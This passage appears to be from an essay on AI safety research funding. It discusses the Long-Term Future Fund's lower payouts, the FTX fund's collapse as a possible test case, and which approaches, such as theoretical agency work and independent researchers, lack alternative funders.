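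AI safety has grown so quickly that there are few recent examples of funding cuts. One exception is the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund that gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Manifund reported in its July 2026 bulletin that the fund's payouts had been higher in the past and that it was in a transitional period that might delay grants. The bulletin doesn't suggest that competition from other risks was the cause, but the case shows that money for untested ideas can become scarcer while total funding for the field grows.

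The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 would make a better test, because its charitable fund had supported both AI safety and biosecurity and shut down suddenly. Someone could list the fund's grantees, sort them by approach, and check which were still working two years later.

Until someone does this, the best guide is who else has a reason to fund each approach. Companies will probably keep funding training methods that improve their products and evaluations that regulators require. Tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons could draw on biosecurity money if AI safety funders cut back. Theoretical work on agency and goals has no comparable alternative funder, and neither does an independent researcher with six months of savings and an untested idea.
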